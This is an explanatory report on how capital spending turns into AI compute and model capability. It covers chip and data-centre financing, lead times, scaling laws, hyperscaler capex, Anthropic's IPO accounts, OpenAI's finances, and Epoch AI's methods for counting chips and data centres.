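# How investment in AI drives the pace of AI progress, and why that pace is hard to plan for

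## How money becomes computing power and computing power becomes capability

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude come out of training, a process in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text, code or images well. Training takes a very large amount of computation, and so does answering the people who then use the model. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, companies and their lenders have paid for the necessary chips, buildings and electricity at a rate that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expected to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI hardware and models.)

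Companies raise money and order chips and data centres, which come into use months or years later. Developers then divide the new capacity between training, experiments and serving customers. If better models result, customers pay more for them, and the revenue helps companies raise more money.

Most of the spending is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres at the greatest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Google owns both a cloud and a frontier developer, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*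 (2026). Compute is the amount of computation available or used. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations or in chip equivalents, usually multiples of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip.

### From a loan to a working chip

In November 2025, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan. For the chips, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. It buys racks of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and the racks are the collateral. Broadcom, a supplier that gains when more TPUs go into service, has promised to cover most of the possible losses on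 $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest portion that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't, which is also repaid last. Separate project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion more to build five data centres, with similar support from Google.

A developer can order far more compute than it has cash for, as long as lenders believe in its future revenue and a richer supplier shares the risk. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for Anthropic, whose revenue later rose about fivefold in five months, but we can't tell from its case how lenders would treat a developer whose sales had stalled.

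The debt turns into compute gradually, because lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. A developer that signs a compute deal usually gets reserved chip capacity, networking and storage rather than buildings, as Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) explains, and someone else has to have built the site.

The delay between deciding to spend and having working capacity is the lead time, and it grows with the size of the order. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

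| What has to happen | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

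Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to how long a project takes. Individual projects differ widely from the estimates: xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will take four to five years, according to the essay's figures. After the roof is complete, workers still have to fit out the building, install racks and connect the network. Epoch AI allows about 150 days for this work in its construction timelines before the data centre first operates.

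The same essay predicts that longer lead times should slow scaling, because investors who are unsure of the returns will scale up in steps and look at the results of each before paying for the next. This slowdown hasn't happened at OpenAI. The essay estimated that the company's compute spending grew about 2.2-fold a year up to mid-2025, and OpenAI has since committed to roughly tripling its budget in 2026. The mechanism may still be sound, since the multi-year projects are only now being built.

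Lead times also make planning hard. A company has to order capacity for customers it will have in one or two years, and small errors in its forecast growth rate compound over that period. Sales multiply about tenfold in two years if they grow 10% a month, but almost 29-fold if they grow 15% a month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026) quotes Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, as saying of his own company that one to two years out, "the range of outcomes starts to be really ..." A developer has to turn customers away if it orders too little capacity and still has to pay for the excess if it orders too much.

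### How developers divide the compute

Training compute is the computation used to create a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model for its users. Ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much in inference, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development in 2025. The year before, a larger share went to research.

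AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of those runs. The runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for smaller experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. The sample is small, and the shares measure dollars rather than computing operations. Still, it follows that extra money can speed progress without making any single training run larger, because it also pays for more attempts to find a better method.

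### From compute to better models

Developers expect a larger training run to produce a better model because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to past training runs, that relates the compute used in a run to the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic, a company that trains coding models, reports using one method to train models at four sizes, each with ten times the compute of the last. The loss fell from 0.890 to 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587. Each further step costs ten times as much as the one before, so steady improvement along such a curve needs exponentially growing budgets.

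Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lowers the cost of a given capability by reducing the compute it requires. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from that progress.

An invented example shows how the factors multiply. A developer spent $100 million on compute for its last big training run and has $300 million for the next. Chips now do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, so the new run gets 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times as much compute. The developer's researchers have also found methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result, so effective compute is 4.2 × 3 = 12.6 times as large.

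The 12.6-fold gain in effective compute is about 3.7 doublings, of which 1.6 came from the bigger budget, 0.5 from better chips and 1.6 from better methods. If the budget had stayed flat, effective compute would still have grown 4.2-fold. Money probably matters more than this split suggests, because the experiments that led to the better methods also used compute. The full gain moves a model a little more than one of Magic's tenfold steps along the curve, which doesn't make it 12.6 times as capable.

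The invented figures are fairly close to real ones. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and that better methods add a two- to sixfold annual gain. Multiplying the last two rates gives annual growth in effective compute of between 10- and 30-fold, a wide range for the central quantity in the subject.

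A new model does not always use more training compute than the last. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute in pretraining (the first and largest phase of training, on a huge body of data) than GPT-4.5 had, yet it did better on a range of tests. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons. The first is lead times, since a run on the old trend would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The second is that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, such as letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own loss figures. They barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which he takes to mean that the gains of that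 period came almost entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for people, and two other measures have become standard. One is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, records how often a model succeeds at each, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Witkin describes the method in *Against the METR graph* and objects that the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of people is small.

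The other yardstick deals with the fact that benchmarks, or standard tests, stop being informative once models score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges results from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one scale. It treats models as examiners treat pupils who sat different papers, and estimates each model's capability *C* together with each benchmark's difficulty *D*. In the Epoch AI method the expected score is

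1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither compute nor release dates enter the calculation, so if the index rises with spending, the formula didn't put the relationship there.

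### Money also follows capability

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026 because of strong demand for models that write code and carry out long tasks. As revenue grew, its compute bill reportedly doubled from around $3 billion to $6 billion a quarter. Investors respond to test results as well as sales. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street studying METR's time-horizon chart for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up.

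Spending and capability have risen together, but this is weak evidence that spending drives progress. They would also rise together if better models merely attracted money, or if a research breakthrough raised both. Scaling laws are stronger evidence, because developers hold the method fixed, change the compute and measure how the loss falls. They establish that more compute improves models, but it is harder to say how much of the actual pace of progress comes from spending.

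A recent case suggests that AI capability can accelerate without faster growth in training compute. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Training compute may well have kept growing at its old rate, though, and AI assistants run on inference compute, which also costs money. Anthropic redacted some of the details, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so outsiders can't check them.

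OpenAI explains its own speed-up in 2026 differently. In the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes the steep recent fall in loss mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation. He gives no breakdown. The two accounts concern different companies and measures, so both may be correct.

### What an unstable pace can mean

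People who call AI progress unstable may have any of three things in mind, and each spoils a plan in its own way.

Growth rates can change. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Projecting the 2023 rate over the next two years would have given 36-fold growth, but actual growth was about sixfold. Capability growth, by contrast, seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration around the time developers began training models to reason in steps, though one of its four measures shows none.

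Capability also arrives in jumps, even when the average rate is steady, because the public gets each new model all at once. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was twice the estimate for the previous leader, a model then two months old. METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the size of the jump is very uncertain. Particular skills can appear even more abruptly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model with slightly lower loss than its predecessors began to solve them one after another. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand at what level of loss this would happen.

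Finally, Bengio and colleagues warn that if the investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut them sharply, which would slow the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Investors who commit money in stages can stop at any stage. The effect on compute would be delayed because sites already under construction would continue to open, and Epoch AI notes that even flat capital spending can increase the stock of compute for years. A collapse in funding would therefore reduce chip orders well before it slowed the improvement of models.

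## Company accounts: how much is being spent and who pays

The hyperscalers are listed companies and have to report their spending every quarter, so their accounts contain the longest record of the AI buildout. Their combined capex grew about eightfold between 2020 and 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*:

| Year | Capex | Change on the year before |
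|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (estimate) | $777 billion | +87% |

Spending dipped in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, and has grown faster every year since, an acceleration that nobody could have predicted from the figures up to 2023.

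The 2026 figure dates from August, and other estimates differ. NDTV Profit (2026) quotes an estimate of $729 billion from researchers at ICICI Bank, while Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) cites an analyst consensus of $794 billion. Some of the gap probably arises because analysts treat leases differently.

### A record quarter

Four of the companies spent about $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, sets their guidance, meaning their own forecasts of the year's capex, beside what they had forecast in January:

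| Company | Capex, July–September | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | about $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

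The companies raised their plans by roughly $90 billion within nine months, so even they had underestimated their spending for the current year by about an eighth. The October total was slightly lower than July's because Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft made the cut because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. A fall in capex can therefore result from supply delays rather than a loss of confidence in AI.

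Capex on this scale has used up most of the companies' spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion over the 12 months to September from $209 billion a year before, by Fitzgerald's count. It was negative in the latest quarter at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Alphabet's fell from $24.5 billion to minus $9.1 billion in a year, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and Amazon reported a fall from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. AI wasn't the only cause at Alphabet, which also paid a European Commission fine during the quarter and built up stocks of TPU systems to sell.

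All four companies are still highly profitable. A company pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over the server's useful life when it calculates profit. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment, which make up around 65% of its technical spending, over about six years. A $6 billion order therefore reduces cash flow by $6 billion on delivery and profit by about $1 billion a year for six years. Chips bought in 2026 will keep reducing profits until about 2032, whatever the companies spend next year.

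### From cash to bonds and shares

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for data centres out of what they earned from advertising, software, shopping and cloud services. They spent a little over a third of their operating cash flow on capex between 2018 and 2021, and 45% between 2022 and 2025. ICICI Bank's researchers expect the share to reach 90% in 2026. That would leave little to pay for dividends and share buybacks or to cover a bad quarter, and the companies have turned to outside investors.

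American hyperscalers turned to bonds first. They had borrowed $220 billion in 2026 by the time of the ICICI report, and about 80% of their bonds run for more than five years. The researchers put all AI-related borrowing for the year, including by smaller companies, at $489–570 billion.

Companies then turned to selling shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Alphabet had announced a plan to raise $80 billion, and Business Standard put the company's planned share issue at $85 billion in November. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion. Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion from debt and shares, half of it by selling new shares gradually at the market price, as 鲍 and 张 report in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*.

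A company that spends its own earnings needs only its board's approval. Once it depends on bond buyers and new shareholders, their opinion of AI affects how much it can build. That opinion can change within days, as it did when technology shares fell after the October results.

Companies have already signed contracts for much of their future spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments (contracts to buy goods or services in future years), plus $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations. Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) have together promised more than $3 trillion, including about $1.3 trillion in future leases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The total isn't all for AI, since it includes content licences at Alphabet and Amazon and some consumer hardware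 at Meta. Some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years, so not all of the total will be spent in the next few years.

### Anthropic's accounts

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public, and amended it a week later. The company's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Daily Sabah, 2026). Its operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025.

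The 2026 quarters look different:

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $14.4 billion | $66.3 billion | $23.3 billion |

Most of these results come from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, and the latest compute cost comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The January–March figures are the half-year totals minus the April–June figures. The April–June compute cost follows from Anthropic's statement that it earned $2.08 per dollar of compute that quarter.

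Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least two-thirds. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and partners' fees. It could presumably have made a large operating profit by training less, but that profit might not have lasted. The company says it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers, The Indian Express (2026) reports.

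Anthropic's return to an operating loss in the third quarter shows how costly a forecasting error can be. Demand exceeded the compute that Anthropic had booked 12 to 18 months earlier, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme in the same quarter, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The compute bill nearly doubled in three months while revenue rose 47%, which matters more than whether the result was just above or just below zero.

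#### Why the net loss is so large

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but its operating loss was only about $1.3 billion. An accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of the net loss, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

The adjustment comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion under a note that converts into 1% of its shares, and the company's value then rises from $100 billion to $300 billion. The note is now worth about $3 billion. Accounting rules treat the note as a debt, so the company records a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid nothing and its business has done well.

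Anthropic's charge has grown with its valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Existing shareholders bear a cost because they own a smaller share of a more valuable company, but the net loss does not measure how fast Anthropic uses up cash.

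#### Three totals for the same promises

Reports of Anthropic's compute commitments give $518 billion, $807 billion and $895 billion, all within five weeks. The numbers cover different sets of contracts.

The $518 billion comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus and covers six partners. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* lists $161.2 billion of chip leases involving Broadcom, at least $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, up to $84.5 billion with xAI, $31.4 billion with Microsoft and about $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD.

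The public prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the individual deals. Tom's Hardware reached $782–807 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) credits the upper figure to MarketWatch. The rise from $518 billion has three parts. The amounts for xAI (by then called SpaceXAI), Microsoft and Google had grown by about $53 billion. Deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, added $86 billion. The remaining $125–150 billion is Anthropic's estimate of what it will pay for further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

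Anthropic gave its own total, $895.4 billion, in the amended filing. About $314 billion of this is purchase commitments, and the rest is leases. The total excludes the further TPU capacity and the AMD deal because neither has a fixed price. At least $250 billion of it must therefore come from contracts that the journalists' sums did not include. Adding the two excluded deals brings the total above $1 trillion.

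None of these figures is the amount Anthropic would owe if it lost all its customers. It can cancel the SpaceXAI contracts, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. About 80% of the $518 billion either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. The Google and Amazon contracts set minimum payments, which Anthropic must pay in full even if it uses less.

The timing of Anthropic's payments probably matters more than their total. About $70 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The rest is due by 2045. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, so the coming year's commitments would use all of it and leave nothing for salaries. The company also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, but once that is spent it will need rapid growth or new investors. Dario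 Amodei, its chief executive, said early in 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year when it had planned for tenfold.

#### The listing

In November, Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion if holders of options and convertible securities turned them all into shares, according to The Tech Portal. The shares closed at $97 on the first day.

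Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the offer price. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists Google and Nvidia with $10 billion each, followed by AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. All seven sell chips or cloud services, and critics call such deals circular financing because the supplier funds its own customer. Anthropic expected about $105 billion from the two sales after fees, which covers roughly the next year and a half of its commitments if nothing else changes.

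### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is not publicly traded, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaked documents and investor presentations. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Research and development cost $19.2 billion. Microsoft received $17.2 billion, about half of OpenAI's spending. OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion also reflects a $41.6 billion charge of the same kind as Anthropic's, part of which the accounts assign to other owners.

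Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin for the quarter was minus 109%, while Anthropic's was 15%.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Partners' fees rose by $2.7 billion in that period, an increase equal to about a sixth of revenue. If partners took a similar share in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue under a method closer to OpenAI's would have been roughly $14 billion,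 still well ahead of OpenAI's.

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and a July presentation raised this to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Oddly, its cash burn forecast improved over the same months. OpenAI now expects negative free cash flow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. This assumes that annual revenue will rise from $36 billion to $350 billion, according to *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (CNA, 2026).

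The closest figure for Anthropic is the $447.5 billion it has contracted to pay by the end of 2030. OpenAI intends to spend $856 billion but has contracts for only part of that, including $138 billion over eight years with Amazon and $250 billion with Microsoft on an undisclosed schedule.

### Startup funding

Before a developer lists its shares, private investors supply most of its capital. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The two rounds raised $187 billion within about three months, nearly as much as Alphabet plans to spend on capital expenditure in the whole year. In November OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that may reach $20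 billion, as Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reports.

"Venture funding" is a loose name for this money. The investors Anthropic (2026) listed in May include venture firms such as Lightspeed, large fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, the Singaporean state investors GIC and Temasek, and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. Hyperscalers also contributed $15 billion that they had promised earlier. Adding startup funding to hyperscaler capex would count some money twice, since a hyperscaler can invest in a developer, receive the money back as rent for compute and spend it on chips.

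Application companies, which build products on top of other companies' models, raise much less money because they don't have to pay for frontier training runs. Chittum's list of late-October deals includes $40 million for Bites, which sells AI-powered video training for frontline workers. Anthropic's May round was about 1,600 times as large, though the comparison is extreme because Bites was at an early stage. With single rounds this big, a yearly total for AI startups can change by $100 billion depending on whether OpenAI raised money before or after New Year. The total is therefore a poor guide to how easily an ordinary application startup can find investors.

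### What capital expenditure figures leave out

Hyperscalers don't report how much of their capex is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter, so about a third went to the rest of the business. Not all of the cloud spending is for AI either.

Goldman Sachs' economists estimate AI spending by assuming that everything a hyperscaler spends above its 2022 level is for AI. Applied to Vanguard's figures, this assumption gives $82 billion in 2024, $257 billion in 2025 and $618 billion in 2026. AI spending would then have grown 2.4-fold from 2025 to 2026, noticeably faster than total capex. The assumption is crude, because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI and ordinary cloud business has grown since. The economists also add private companies and companies outside the United States, and estimate AI investment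 at about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. Two separate checks, one based on company profits and the other on government and trade data, gave similar totals.

Price changes are harder to adjust for, because companies publish their total capex but not the quantities they bought or the prices they paid. If chips, memory and buildings all cost 20% more than a year earlier, the 87% rise in capex in 2026 would buy only 56% more of them. Better chips have the opposite effect, since they provide more computing power per dollar. The spending totals alone aren't enough to measure either effect.

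Leases keep some spending out of the hyperscalers' capex figures or delay when it appears in their accounts. Meta has a 20% stake in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors pay for most of the construction, so most of the cost stays out of Meta's capex and appears in its accounts later as rent. Anthropic's chip leases are also missing from the hyperscalers' figures, because separate companies own the chips. Broadcom announced another such arrangement, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic published its prospectus.

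## Counts of chips, data centres and users: how spending speeds deployment

Company accounts record what hardware cost, but chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It splits this between chip models, using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. For example, if Nvidia earned $25 billion from H100s in a quarter at an average of $25,000 each, it would have shipped a million of them.

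Two totals from Nvidia can be used to check Epoch AI's model of chip sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The combined estimate is only about 2% too low, but Blackwell chips are much more powerful, so an error in the split still distorts the estimate of computing power.

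Estimates for other makers are rougher. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom for them and divides that by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's margin. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's chips. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in its *AI Chip Sales* have an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

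To count different types of chips together, Epoch AI compares how many 8-bit arithmetic operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The comparison uses maximum speeds from data sheets, and speeds in real use can differ.

By this measure, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running yet. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in use if chips take three months to install and 12 million if they take six, so assuming the longer time lowers the estimate by a quarter.

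Epoch AI estimates that the computing power available from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, explains that this is a trend through each quarter's sales, so it describes new chips rather than the whole stock, and it includes the surge of 2023. Since 2024 growth has slowed to 2.5-fold a year, at which sales double every nine months instead of every seven. Three more years at the higher rate would multiply quarterly sales by 36, compared with 16 at the lower rate. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

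A single quarter can differ greatly from either trend. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about a tenth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

### Finding data centres from satellite images

Epoch AI also counts data centres directly. Its researchers look for news reports, company announcements and building permits, and then buy satellite images of the site. An AI data centre produces so much heat that most of its cooling equipment stands outside or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it. The researchers count the cooling units, estimate each unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans, and calculate

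IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. To allow for heat from lights and power supplies, Epoch AI assumes that a whole Google site draws at most 1.2 times its IT power, the electricity its computers can draw. The building's IT power could therefore be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

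The method can produce large errors when someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for its size. In its *Methodology* for data centres, Epoch AI now estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI counts 99 sites in the database, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. In December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It is missing many sites below 100 megawatts and most sites in China. When it held 86 sites, only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to a lack of open sources rather than a lack of construction.

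The chip count and the data centre count are not independent evidence. Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a building contains, so it infers them from its estimates of what the owner has bought. It also calculates the coverage figure from chip sales. An error in the sales data would therefore affect both counts.

A data centre's capacity is an upper limit on its use. Average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Power consumption is also only a rough measure of useful work, since failed experiments use electricity too.

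Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single data centre site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 40% more computing power from each watt every year.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that the five main hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of these were TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Of the compute sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*), so they probably understate China's share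 somewhat.

Much of this hardware does other work than running or training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers used this much compute in December 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
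| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably working. The intervals are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a large part of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Smaller developers, freely downloadable models and fields such as robotics probably account for much of the rest of the world's compute, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

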